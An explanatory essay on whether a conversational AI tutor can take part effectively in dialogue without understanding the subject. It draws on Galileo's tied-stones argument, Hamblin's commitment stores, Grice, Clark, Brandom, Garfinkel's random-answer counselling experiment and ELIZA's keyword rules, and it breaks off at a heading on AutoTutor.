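# Whether a conversational AI can take part effectively in dialogue without understanding what is said

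## The question and the terms it needs

A conversational AI is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language. Most of those in wide use run on language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to hold conversations. Some serve as AI tutors, which teach students through conversation. An AI tutor can ask a useful question, correct a mistake and leave the student knowing more than before. In trials of AI tutors, researchers often measure the learning gain, the improvement in students' test scores over a period of instruction. Philosophers, computer scientists and education researchers disagree about what such success reveals. Some take good conversation as a sign that the program understands the subject. Others think a program could converse and teach well while understanding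 nothing, or without any awareness that its words mean something.

A student in a physics lesson types that a heavy ball falls faster than a light one. The tutor, which runs on a language model, replies, "Suppose you tied the two balls together and dropped them. Would the pair fall faster than the heavy ball alone, or slower?" The student answers that the pair would fall faster, since the two together weigh more. Then she hesitates, because by her reasoning the light ball is slower and should hold the heavy one back. A minute later she writes that it can't be both, so something must be wrong with her first claim.

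Galileo used the same question in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati argues for the new physics and Simplicio defends Aristotle. Fowler reproduces the passage in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Salviati supposes that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four. If they are tied together, they should fall at less than eight, because the slower stone slows the faster one. But the two stones together are heavier than the large one alone, so a heavier body would fall more slowly than a lighter one. This contradicts Simplicio's premise, and he admits that he is "all at sea".

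How much this proves is disputed. Heck (2013), replying to a reader's question on a philosophy website, says the thought experiment can uncover a contradiction among views people already hold but proves nothing positive by itself. One could deny, for instance, that the tied bodies are connected in the right way to fall faster together. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, doubts both that the argument refutes Aristotle and that it can establish Galileo's own law. Salviati himself limits the conclusion to bodies of the same material and admits that in air the heavier ball lands two finger-breadths ahead. So the tutor's question brought two of the student's assumptions into conflict, as intended, but did not give her the law of fall.

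### Three claims about the tutor

Someone reading the student's exchange with the tutor could ask whether the tutor's move worked, whether the tutor understands falling bodies, and whether it is aware of what its sentence means.

Whether the move worked depends on what happened in the exchange. A dialogue move is a contribution identified by what it does in the exchange, such as hinting, questioning, asserting or correcting. A *functional participant* is anything whose dialogue moves fit the exchange well enough for the exchange to continue and serve its purpose, whatever happens inside the participant. Because the purpose matters, "Without air, all bodies fall at the same rate" would have been a fine reply in a quiz but a poor one in a lesson meant to let the student find her own mistake. *ConvoLearn* (2026), a dataset for training AI tutors, illustrates the contrast with a student who asks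 why the dinosaurs disappeared. A tutor that merely passes on knowledge states that an asteroid caused the extinction, while a dialogic tutor gets the student to compare theories, weigh evidence and refine an explanation, adapting each move to what the student has just contributed. An observer can look for all of this in the transcript without examining the program.

*Understanding of content* is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, shown in explaining, inferring and handling new cases. It comes in degrees. Salviati shows it when Simplicio objects that the small stone adds its weight to the large one and so cannot slow it down. Salviati replies that the small stone adds weight on a balance, where the large stone is at rest and holds it up. In free fall the small stone does not press on the large one, just as a pursuer cannot strike a man with a lance if the man is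 running away at the same speed. The reply connects weight, pressure and motion to meet an objection that the opening question did not anticipate. A tutor that asked the same good opening question but answered Simplicio's objection with nonsense would have shown very little understanding.

*Awareness of meaning* is the conscious grasp of what words mean. An English speaker hears "the stones are tied together" as a statement about stones, while a person who knows no English hears only sounds. The tutor is aware of what its sentence means if something like the English speaker's experience occurs when the program produces it.

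People can take part effectively in a dialogue without understanding its subject, or understand the subject and take part badly. Suppose a substitute teacher knows no physics but has a card with this instruction: if a student claims that heavy things fall faster, ask what happens when you tie two together. He reads out the question, and the student finds the contradiction in her claim. He took part effectively and knew what his sentence meant, but he could not have answered Simplicio's objection. A physicist who understands falling bodies thoroughly may do worse if she responds with a twenty-minute explanation of air resistance that the student stops following within two minutes.

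A person can also be aware of what a sentence means without understanding it well. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives the example "Quarks have half-integer spin". He takes the sentence to be true and would produce it if asked for a fact about quarks, but he could give only the vaguest explanation of it. Simplicio is in much the same position when he follows Salviati's words perfectly well but cannot comprehend the claim.

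The reverse case, understanding without awareness, is harder to find among people. A physicist in dreamless sleep presumably still understands falling bodies, though she is not aware of any meaning at that moment. But she will wake up, and anyone who thinks understanding depends on consciousness can reply that hers consists in what she can think through when awake. The example shows that understanding can persist while awareness lapses, but not that something could understand physics without ever being aware of anything.

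### How the program produces its reply

A language model builds its reply one small piece of text at a time. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units with a numerical weight on each connection. Given the text so far, the network computes how probable each possible next piece is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. After "Suppose you tied the two balls", the word "together" would get a high probability and "yesterday" a low one. The weights are set by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers first run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. In the process, the network forms internal representations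 of patterns, which no programmer wrote by hand. In a later stage, called post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples, reward outputs that match people's preferences and, for tasks such as mathematics, reward answers that a check confirms. Newer "reasoning" systems also generate intermediate steps before the final answer.

An AI tutor is such a model together with what its builders add to it. They begin with written instructions. Beale (2025), in *Dialogic Pedagogy for Large Language Models*, observes that a model tends to give the answer outright by default, and suggests instructing it to withhold the answer and ask a simpler, related question first. If the student is still stuck, the tutor gives a larger hint, and only then a full explanation. The builders can also supply course material, such as textbooks or lecture notes, which the program searches for passages that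 match the student's message and adds to the model's input. Beale made tutors for his own children from the syllabus, five years of exam papers with answers, and study guides, and each took him less than fifteen minutes. The model's weights do not change as the student types, so the chat interface stores the conversation and, as Frankish explains, feeds all of it back with every new message, up to a certain length. Some products also keep notes on a user between conversations. Builders may add other components as well. Malhotra (2026), in *A Faculty-Constructed AI Tutor for Personalized Learning and Remediation*, describes a system for a pharmacy school's immunology course in which a 20-item quiz covering six areas of the subject triggers AI remediation at different levels.

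The question about the tied balls could therefore have reached the student by several routes. The model may have learned Galileo's argument from texts that retell it. A physics teacher may have written the question into the course notes, and the program retrieved it from there. Or the builders may have instructed the model to answer every doubtful generalisation with a case that challenges it, and the model generated this one. The student sees the same words in each case, and they help her equally, but the grounds for crediting the tutor with a grasp of physics differ a great deal.

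The term "the tutor" is also ambiguous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the partner in a conversation is best thought of as a virtual entity tied to that conversation's memory thread, not as the abstract model or the hardware. A student deals with the whole program, including its instructions and materials, so a question about tutoring is naturally a question about that program. But a philosopher who denies that the *model* understands physics leaves open whether the whole system does.

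### Mediating meaning

The question originated with people, whatever route it took. A system mediates meaning when ideas that some people have written down reach another person through it. Galileo wrote out the argument, translators and textbook authors restated it, developers collected texts of that kind, and the student now reads the idea in a reply to her own remark.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put this at the centre of their account of language models. They write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's outputs. They group the models with writing, print and internet search as ways of getting at what other people know. But they say that, unlike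 a library catalogue, which summarises information, a language model can reorganise and recombine it, turning ornate prose into plain language or a simple argument into flowery metaphor.

A person or thing can mediate other people's meaning with or without understanding it. Nobody credits a printed book with understanding physics, but a physics teacher who learned Galileo's argument of the two stones from a book may understand it completely. Farrell and colleagues also hold that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply sample and generate text. That separate claim needs its own evidence about how the models work, since mediation alone would count just as much against the teacher's understanding.

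### Where the disagreements lie

Frankish, who tries to be as generous to language models as he can, accepts that their replies largely meet the standards of cooperative conversation. He also grants them beliefs, on what he calls a shallow theory. On this theory, to believe something is to be disposed to respond suitably across a wide range of situations, and neither particular inner workings nor conscious thought is required. To test the idea, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, then asked related questions: whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where an admirer of Balzac should travel to see the town. He thinks nobody could have predicted the answers without attributing to the program the belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv.

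Frankish does not credit a language model with any wish to communicate. It has no needs that informing or advising someone would serve, so he interprets it as playing a "chat game", much as a chess computer plays chess. On his account, our tutor made a fitting move but did not, strictly speaking, ask the student anything. His view therefore allows the tutor to be a functional participant, which requires only making the fitting move, but not a communicative partner.

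Beale's related worry is that educational dialogue thrives on authentic questions, but an AI that can generate the answer to its own question is unlikely to be curious about it. Salviati was not curious either, because he knew where his question led, as teachers usually do. A lack of curiosity therefore cannot by itself disqualify a tutor.

Other theories, which Frankish calls deep, identify beliefs with internal states that represent the world and that a system can use in reasoning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, and they also consider the models' dispositions to act. Chalmers prefers to speak of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets people discuss what a system is disposed to do without deciding whether its beliefs are genuine. None of these positions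 establishes whether a system understands falling bodies in particular, since a system could have beliefs about where Balzac married and still mishandle Simplicio's objection.

Whether understanding requires awareness of meaning is also disputed. The dispute is complicated by the word "conscious", which can refer to experience or only to the availability of information for reasoning and report. If participation is defined functionally, it does not require awareness. But whether it does is still an open question for anyone who believes that real dialogue requires a speaker who means something by the words. Some philosophers deny that the three claims can be separated, either because they think understanding consists of responding well across enough situations or because they assume from the outset that it is a conscious state.

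## What taking part in a dialogue requires

Piwek (2017) points out in *Dialogue with computers* that three of the conversational senses of "dialogue" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* define it as something people do. By those definitions, an AI tutor could never take part in a dialogue, however well its lessons went. At the other extreme, a functional participant only has to make moves that fit the exchange. Most theories of conversation fall between the two. Some require a participant to keep track of what it has said, and others require it to mean something by what it says or to make sure that its partner has understood. How much the tutor in the physics lesson has to understand depends on which of these requirements one accepts.

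### Keeping track of commitments

Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher and computer scientist, described dialogue as a game with rules in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, sets out the rules of one such game, the Why-Because System with Questions. Two players take turns. Each has a commitment store, which is a list of statements that both players can see. The moves are these:

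- "Assertion A" adds the statement A to the speaker's store.
- "No commitment A" removes A from the speaker's store, or makes clear that it was never there.
- "Question A, B" asks whether the hearer thinks the listed statements are true, and the hearer has to reply.
- "Why A?" asks for an argument. The hearer must assert A again, withdraw it with "No commitment A", or supply a premise B together with "if B, then A".
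- "Resolve A" asks a player who is committed both to A and to its negation to say where he stands.

Hamblin cared about the last move because he wanted to model Socratic discussion, in which a questioner leads someone into contradicting himself. The physics lesson is such a discussion. Let H be the student's claim that a heavier body falls faster than a lighter one, F the claim that the tied pair falls faster than the heavy ball alone, and S the claim that the pair falls slower than the heavy ball alone.

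| Move | Student's store | Tutor's store |
|---|---|---|
| The student asserts H | H | empty |
| The tutor asks whether F or S | H | empty |
| The student asserts F | H, F | empty |
| The student sees that S follows too, and asserts it | H, F, S | empty |
| The student withdraws H | F, S | empty |

Hamblin's players must take turns, so in a strict version the tutor would have to make further moves between the student's later ones. Withdrawing H also does not remove what the student inferred from it. She is still on record as holding both F and S, and the tutor could now ask her to resolve them.

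The student's recorded commitments can differ from her beliefs. In the minute before her last message she had presumably begun to doubt H, yet H stayed in her store until she typed something. Under Hamblin's fuller definition of 1971, which Walton quotes, a speaker is also committed to whatever clearly follows from what he has said or agreed to, so the student may have been committed to S before it occurred to her. In another article Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or an inference from how a person speaks and acts in an exchange. Hamblin thought of it as an inference. A player's store gives a kind of persona, a reconstructed profile of beliefs, and a debater who argues for a view she rejects will have a store full of claims she does not believe.

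The tutor exposed the contradiction without committing itself to any statement, so its commitment store stayed empty throughout. The rules therefore did not require it to have a view about falling bodies, let alone understand them. Hamblin also considered, but did not adopt, a rule that a player may ask "Why A?" only if the other player is committed to A and the asker is not. Under that rule, the student could never demand a reason from a tutor that only asks questions. Without that rule she could, but the tutor could answer "No commitment" every time. A program that did so would follow the rules but teach badly.

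Piwek distinguishes the rules of a dialogue game, which determine the legitimate moves at each point, from the strategy a player uses to choose among them. The rules of chess, for example, allow many bad moves. Similarly, the tutor could have asked "Is the heavy ball red?" instead of the question about the tied balls without breaking any rules, so the quality of the tutor's question depends on the strategy. Hamblin's rules don't specify where a good strategy comes from, so it could come from a physicist's insight or from the substitute teacher's card.

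Behaviour that looks informal can still come from rules, a point Piwek takes from Alan Turing to answer doubts that real conversation follows rules at all. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from the old ones. So a rule-governed system can be unpredictable, though it does not follow that human conversation is one.

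A more serious difficulty is that the formal game begins with moves that someone has already identified. The student writes "it can't be both", but nothing in those words marks them as a withdrawal of H. To keep the stores correctly from ordinary English, a system has to work out which statement she is giving up, and that seems to require at least some understanding of how her words relate to falling balls.

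*Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) reports that Hamblin also had a more ambitious view, in which the rules of dialogue themselves would determine what counts as a statement or a question. He thought that all properties of linguistic entities could be determined "from the broad pattern of their use". On this view, the tutor's sentence is a question because of the replies it calls for, whether or not the program is curious about anything. But this also makes it harder to say that the tutor takes part without understanding, because if use determines what a statement means, someone who uses it correctly in enough dialogues has little left to learn about its meaning. Hamblin thought the project was too large to carry out and left it as a sketch.

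### Meaning something by the words

In 1957 the British philosopher Paul Grice gave an account of what it takes for a speaker to mean something, as distinct from what the words conventionally mean. On this account, someone who tells a friend that it is raining intends the friend to believe that it is raining, to recognise this intention, and to hold the belief partly because of that recognition. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else and drawing him a picture of the same scene. Only the drawing is a case of speaker meaning, because it works only if the husband sees what the other person is trying to tell him, whereas the photograph would persuade him even if he did not realise that anyone wanted to persuade him.

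The intended result of a question is an answer. A teacher who asks about the tied balls intends the student to work out how the pair would fall, to see that the teacher wants this, and to work it out partly for that reason. The argument against the program is that speaker meaning requires layered intentions like these and a language model has none, so it means nothing by its words. The sentence on the screen still has its ordinary English meaning, and the student reads it easily.

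Whether the program lacks intentions is open to dispute. Frankish denies that chatbots have any wish to communicate, while Chalmers leaves open whether their quasi-desires are real desires. Suppose the tutor withholds the answer, checks whether the student has found the contradiction and tries a different case if she has not. Someone who explains intentions by dispositions could say that it intends her to find the contradiction. The higher layers of intention are harder to explain this way, because the tutor would also have to intend her to recognise that aim, and nothing in its behaviour needs that explanation. The student would find the contradiction in her own assumptions even if she thought the question had appeared by accident. In this respect the question resembles Grice's photograph. The same is true when a human teacher asks it, though, and we do not usually conclude that the teacher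 meant nothing. So either the layered account is too strict for arguments and leading questions, or it has to allow that the teacher's further intentions play no part in how the student finds the contradiction.

A second reply is that a person supplies the intention. A sign on a gate can mean "keep out" because the farmer who put it up meant that. If a physics teacher wrote the question about the balls into the course notes for students who make this mistake, the program may be passing on something the teacher meant. If the model composed the question from patterns in its training, it is hard to find anyone who intended that question for that student, since the builders intended only that the tutor ask helpful questions.

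A substitute teacher who reads a physics question from a card can meet Grice's condition without knowing much physics. He intends the student to answer and intends her to recognize that intention. He therefore means something by his question, even though he could not discuss her reply.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Tutors also make statements. After the student's last message, the program might write, "Without air, all bodies fall at the same rate." A teacher who wrote this would be asserting it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) define the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion as the view that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that at least some of what current chatbots write is assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cites nine works, published between 2010 and 2024, that say chatbots make assertions.

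The case for counting an AI tutor's sentence as an assertion is easiest to see if asserting means taking on a commitment. In Walton's version of Hamblin's dialogue game, someone who asserts a statement is committed to it and has to defend it if asked. A student can treat the tutor's sentence as a commitment of this kind. She can rely on it, ask why it is true, and point out conflicts with what the tutor wrote earlier.

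The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion depends on "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". An honest speaker and a liar both make such a decision. If a program decides nothing and believes nothing, it can be neither honest nor dishonest, and on Williams's view its output is not an assertion. A similar argument holds that asserting is an intentional action, and that intentional actions come from prior intentions.

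*Cooperative Speech* argues that this reasoning is too quick. A defender of chatbots can grant that language models will never decide, believe or intend anything, and call what they produce "quasi-assertion". Showing that quasi-assertion is an inhuman form of communication would still take a separate argument. This seems right, and it shifts the dispute from whether the output counts as assertion to the differences that might matter to the student. One such difference is responsibility. A teacher who states a falsehood in class can be blamed for it and has her own standing to protect. A program can print a correction, but a student who fails an exam because of its mistake will complain to the school or the company, not to the program.

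Williams and Bayne take seriously both the objections to the view that chatbots make assertions and the considerations in its favour. They look at how assertion develops in a person's life and argue for an intermediate category, *proto-assertion*, to which they assign the output of chatbots. The idea is plausible for children. A toddler who says "doggy gone" tells her father something, though she may not yet be able to lie about it or defend it. The tutor can give three reasons why bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum, which she could not do for her claim, but it lacks her attachment to what she is talking about. The category allows for such partial cases but leaves open which parts of assertion matter most.

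Settling this debate either way would not show whether the tutor understands physics. Frankish can assert that quarks have half-integer spin while barely understanding what that means. The tutor also helped the student by asking a question, which did not commit it to anything.

### Making sure the other has understood

The American psychologist Herbert Clark studied conversation as something that partners do together. They build on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. On the account Clark developed with colleagues in the 1980s and 1990s, one partner says something and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a paraphrase or a relevant next remark. What was said joins the common ground, and the partners go on, only once both believe that the hearer has understood it well enough for their present purpose.

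Suppose the student had answered that neither is faster, because balls that are tied together land together. She would have compared the balls with each other, but the tutor had asked her to compare the pair with the heavy ball dropped by itself. Her answer would reveal the misunderstanding, so the tutor could explain which comparison it meant and she could answer again. Noticing and fixing a misunderstanding in this way is called repair. Without it, the lesson would have gone wrong at the second message, even though the tutor's question was a good one.

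*Performance without understanding* (Pütz and Esposito, 2024) summarises research on recorded conversations, which found that each turn shows how its speaker took the previous one. The research also found that a conversation can continue as long as there is no sign of misunderstanding. A program can often meet that standard by producing a relevant next message. Clark has a stronger requirement, that both partners believe they have understood each other, so each must be able to have beliefs about what the other has understood.

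It is less clear what form those beliefs must take. *Mind Reading at Work* (2021) remarks that many readers will assume common ground has to be represented symbolically, as explicit statements in something like Hamblin's store, and that engineers are at least sceptical of this. A language model receives the whole transcript with each new message, but a shared transcript is not the same as common ground. As Pütz and Esposito observe, people remember the gist of what their partner was doing, so the student does not remember a transcript. If she misread the second message, she and the program have the same text before them but do not share an understanding of it.

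Clark's account therefore requires a participant to understand what its partner means, which is less than understanding the subject. The substitute teacher can do this. A program that understood nothing could give the student every sign of having understood her, and she would then rely on common ground that did not exist. She might still find her mistake, because the exchange has a modest purpose and she does most of the reasoning herself.

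### Understanding on the receiver's side

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated understanding as a part of communication that the receiver performs, and he rejected the idea that communication carries a thought from one mind to another. In Pütz and Esposito's summary, the participants are black boxes to one another. A receiver uses the message to produce thoughts of her own, which depend on her history and interests and differ from the sender's. The student, for example, produces the contradiction herself by adding an assumption about what a slow ball does to a fast one, which is not in the tutor's question. A teacher who knew Galileo's argument by heart could not have transferred the thought to her either.

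The sociologist Elena Esposito applies Luhmann's theory to machines under the name *artificial communication*. If participants need not share thoughts, one of them need not have any, as long as its responses inform the user, suit the context and follow the exchange as it changes. Pütz and Esposito think chatbots became good partners because developers stopped trying to imitate human reasoning and instead trained systems on large numbers of examples. The intelligence in the exchange belongs to the people who wrote those examples and to the user. This fits Farrell and colleagues' view of the models as a way to reach what other people know.

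The theory describes the tutor's messages to the student better than hers to the tutor. When she writes to the program that it can't be both, nobody understands her message if, as Pütz and Esposito hold, only human partners understand. By Luhmann's standard, that half of the exchange is then incomplete. The conversation continues because the program turns her text into another message that *she* can understand. One might say the program participates as a source of messages, but not as a receiver. The theory also only allows for a participant that does not understand. For evidence of whether language models are such participants, Pütz and Esposito turn to transcripts of conversations with ChatGPT.

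Integrational linguists, who follow Roy Harris, start from similar observations and deny that the machine takes part at all. In their view, signs do not exist before an exchange, and people make them by fitting their activities together. *Chatting with chatbots* (Duncker, 2020) gives the example of a text message asking someone to buy red wine for the evening. Buying the wine is part of interpreting the message, because the sender anticipated it when writing. A chatbot, on Duncker's description, treats a message as a string of characters, matches the parts against an inventory of known forms and looks for a built-in skill that fits. A weather bot fills in the place and time in a prepared sentence. It produces sentences but no utterances, because there is no one at the other end. A person who takes an umbrella after reading its forecast is not responding to a partner, just as someone who looks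 at a watch is not responding to the watchmaker.

Duncker was writing about scripted bots and early trained ones. A current language model can compose replies to remarks that no programmer foresaw, so the part of the argument about a fixed inventory of skills is now much weaker. The part based on Harris's theory does not depend on the technology. Harris held that communication presupposes human physical and mental capacities, which no computer has. But this excludes machines without considering what they do in a conversation, and someone who does not already accept Harris's theory has little reason to grant it. Duncker does allow that chatbots display communicative behaviour, which is all that a functional participant needs.

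### Giving and asking for reasons

The American philosopher Robert Brandom often introduces his view of language with a question, quoted in Wanderer's *Parrots*, about how a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" in the presence of red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Both respond to red things correctly, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature. Brandom answers that the person knows how the claim relates to others. She knows that a red thing is coloured and is not green, and that a scarlet thing is red. If someone doubts her, she can say that she saw it in good light. The parrot can do none of this, so its noise is not a claim.

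Brandom's theory, inferentialism, explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in inferences. Brandom (2018) describes the content of a declarative sentence as what can both serve as a reason and need one. On this view, understanding a claim means knowing in practice what follows from it, what would support it and what it excludes.

On this theory, the partners in a conversation keep score of one another's commitments, much as Hamblin's players do. They also track *entitlement*, which is whether a speaker has adequate reason for what she has said. In the physics lesson, H, together with the student's other assumptions, commits her to both F and S, which exclude each other. The tutor's question makes this conflict explicit. The student cannot be entitled to both claims, so she has to give up H or one of the assumptions she combined with it.

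A full participant would have to handle the rest of the lesson too. It would have to treat "the two weigh more" as a reason for F and see which assumption the student needs for S. If she raised Simplicio's objection, it would have to answer with a reason instead of repeating the question. It would also have to give reasons for its own claims when she asked for them. On Brandom's view, understanding of content shows itself in these abilities, so anything that has them all already understands the subject. The tutor therefore could not take a full part in a discussion of falling bodies and understand nothing about them, because that understanding is part of being a full participant.

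The substitute teacher still succeeded as a functional participant, but by Brandom's standard he took only a small part in the discussion of physics, since he could not have said what followed from the student's answer. A script can cover a few moves, but the longer and freer the conversation, the more of these connections a participant has to master to keep up.

Someone could object that a language model has only learned to produce "not green" after "red", just as a parrot can learn to produce "red" at the sight of a tomato. A follower of Brandom can answer that understanding consists in practical mastery of connections like the one between "red" and "not green", so a system that uses enough of them correctly in new cases understands what it says. This answers part of the objection, but Brandom's speakers also hold one another responsible for what they say, and it is not obvious that a program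 that produces the right conclusion is bound by it as a speaker is. The same problem arose in the debate about assertion.

A program that handles only text can draw many inferences from "red" but has never picked out anything red, whereas the parrot can pick out red things but infers nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether the role of a word like "red" has to include links to perception. This matters less for Galileo's argument, since Salviati leads Simplicio into the contradiction without dropping a stone.

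Brandom does not make understanding depend on experience. In his writing on artificial intelligence, he discusses functionalism, which explains a mental state by its role in a larger system. He thinks it is more promising for sapience, which includes states such as belief, than for sentience, which includes pains and sensations of red. His view therefore links taking part in dialogue to understanding content, and treats awareness of meaning as a separate matter.

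### Where participation and understanding come apart

Hamblin's rules alone allow a participant that understands nothing about falling bodies, and so does Luhmann's theory. Grice's account also allows such a participant, but only if it has the right intentions. The substitute teacher easily meets that condition, but the program may not. Even a program that understood physics very well would not meet the condition if it had no wish to tell anyone anything. The integrational linguists would also exclude such a program, because it is not human.

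On Clark's account, a participant has to understand its partner, however much or little it knows about the subject. In a lesson, it is hard to understand the partner without understanding some of the subject. To see what the student is giving up when she writes "it can't be both", the tutor has to see which of her statements conflict, and that takes some knowledge of physics. Only Brandom requires a participant to understand the subject in order to take part fully.

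People who say the tutor takes part without understanding therefore rely on a fairly undemanding idea of participation, such as making correct moves in a game or sending messages the student can interpret. Someone who accepts Brandom's idea and agrees that the tutor took a full part in the discussion has already granted that it understands.

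## Dialogue partners that work with little or no grasp of the content

A dialogue partner can be very simple if it only has to send messages that a person can interpret. By 1959 the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had used a table of random numbers in this role. Later programs used keyword rules, then statistics about which words occur together, and eventually language models. We know exactly how the older systems produced each reply, which makes it easier to see whether the meaning in a conversation came from the person or the system.

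### Advice from a table of random numbers

*Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), first distributed at a congress in 1959, describes an experiment with ten undergraduates. The researchers told them that a psychiatry department was looking for new ways to give advice about personal problems. Each student spoke over an intercom to an experimenter in the next room, who was introduced as a trainee counsellor. The student described a serious problem and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The experimenter answered each one after a standard pause. The student then unplugged the intercom, recorded what he made of the answer, and plugged it back in to ask the next question.

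The answers had nothing to do with the questions. Garfinkel had fixed their order in advance with a table of random numbers, divided evenly between yes and no, and all students who asked the same number of questions got the same series. He reproduces two of the conversations. One student was Jewish and was dating a girl who was not, and he suspected that his father disapproved. The other was doing badly in physics. Their first nine answers were identical:

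| Answer | What the first student had asked | What the second student had asked |
|---|---|---|
| No | whether to go on dating her | whether to change his major |
| Yes | whether to discuss it further with his father | whether he could get a physics degree |
| Yes | whether to go on dating her if his father agreed but did not seem to mean it | whether he could improve his study habits |
| Yes | whether his mother should talk to his father | whether he had enough incentive to get the degree |
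| No | whether to tell the girl about the trouble at home | whether he could study successfully at home |
| No | whether he could fairly ask her to convert if they married | whether to study at school every evening |
| Yes | whether to raise their children in a neutral religion | whether to study in the campus library |
| No | whether to move away from both families | whether he could develop good enough study habits |
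| No | whether to tell the children about the religious difference or hide it | whether he could still get the degree |

The first student took the opening "no" as a sign that an outsider might see something he could not. The third answer surprised him, and he decided that the counsellor didn't know enough about his father. His ninth question offered two alternatives, so "no" did not tell him which to choose, but he said he agreed with the answer because the children should be told. Afterwards he said that the answers had "a lot of meaning" to him and that he would have given himself most of them.

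The second student heard that he could improve his study habits and, five questions later, that he could not develop good ones. He did not object, and he built his next question on the later answer. When he later asked whether he should leave school, the answer was yes. He gathered from the conversation that he should quit and take a commission in the Air Force.

All ten students got through the exchange without difficulty. Garfinkel reports that they typically heard each answer as a reply to their question and felt they saw directly what the adviser had in mind. He explains this by what the sociologist Karl Mannheim called the *documentary method of interpretation*, in which a person treats what she sees or hears as evidence of an underlying pattern, then uses her idea of the pattern to interpret the next piece of evidence. The students assumed that an adviser was thinking about their problem.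 They formed an idea of his opinion from the first answer and used it to interpret the second. When an answer didn't fit, they revised their idea of what he knew or meant but still assumed he was advising them.

The experiment became better known through the third chapter of Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He designed it as a demonstration to exaggerate the documentary method. It shows that people *can* hold a long and apparently meaningful conversation with a partner whose replies are unrelated to anything they say. Because it had no comparison group, such as students who received a real counsellor's answers, we cannot tell from it how often people find sense in random advice, or how much the name of a psychiatry department influenced these students.

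Whether the random series was a functional participant depends on the purpose of the conversation. It worked quite well for getting the first student to think through his family's likely reactions. As advice it was worthless, and possibly harmful to a student who came away believing that someone had considered his case and told him to drop out. The method would not have been much use in the physics lesson either. If the student had asked whether the tied pair falls faster than the heavy ball, a random yes or no might have led her to invent a reason for it, but it would not have directed her to the conflict between her assumptions.

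### ELIZA and its keyword rules

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program whose replies depend on what the user types. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it to run with interchangeable scripts. The best-known script imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who gets patients to talk by turning their own statements back to them.

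Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for words in its dictionary of keywords and finds "you". It then tries the patterns that the script attaches to this keyword. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this pattern, so the program divides it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern comes with a template for the reply:

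WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU

The 3 stands for the third part of the user's sentence. The program inserts "hate" and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

Any word could replace "hate". Weizenbaum gives the example of a rule that turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. If the physics student typed "I am sure the heavy ball falls faster", this rule would produce "How long have you been sure the heavy ball falls faster". The reply is grammatical and on topic, but it wouldn't help her.

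Other rules make the program look more perceptive. Some keywords take precedence over others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", and the reply can be "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program also stores some of the sentences in which the user has typed "my", and can bring them back later. Early in the sample conversation, the patient types that her boyfriend made her attend the session. Much later, in reply to a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, she types "Bullies". The program then prints a question about whether that is connected with her boyfriend making her attend. It does this because "Bullies" contains no keyword from the script, and when a message contains none, the program sometimes prints a stored sentence with a stock phrase in front of it. The question reads as though a therapist had noticed a similarity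 between the father and the boyfriend, but the reader supplies that connection.

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient says that she went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she will assume that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stresses that the speaker contributes this assumption herself, along with the knowledge and insight she credits to her partner. His explanation closely resembles the documentary method. He also reports that some people who used the program were very hard to convince that it was not human, although the largest dictionary anyone had tried contained only about 50 keywords.

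A physics tutor has less freedom to seem ignorant, because the student will eventually want to know whether her answer is right. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what he was told, not whether he could keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded almost everything users typed, so it had little to draw conclusions from. It was also designed to hide its failures to understand. Weizenbaum thought a more useful program would have to reveal them so that the user could supply what was missing.

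An ELIZA script for Galileo's argument could print the question about the tied balls whenever a message contained the words "heavier" and "faster". The program would work like the substitute teacher's card and, like the teacher, would fail as soon as the student raised something the card did not cover. A better version would need many more scripted replies and a better way of choosing among them.

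### AutoTutor's cycle

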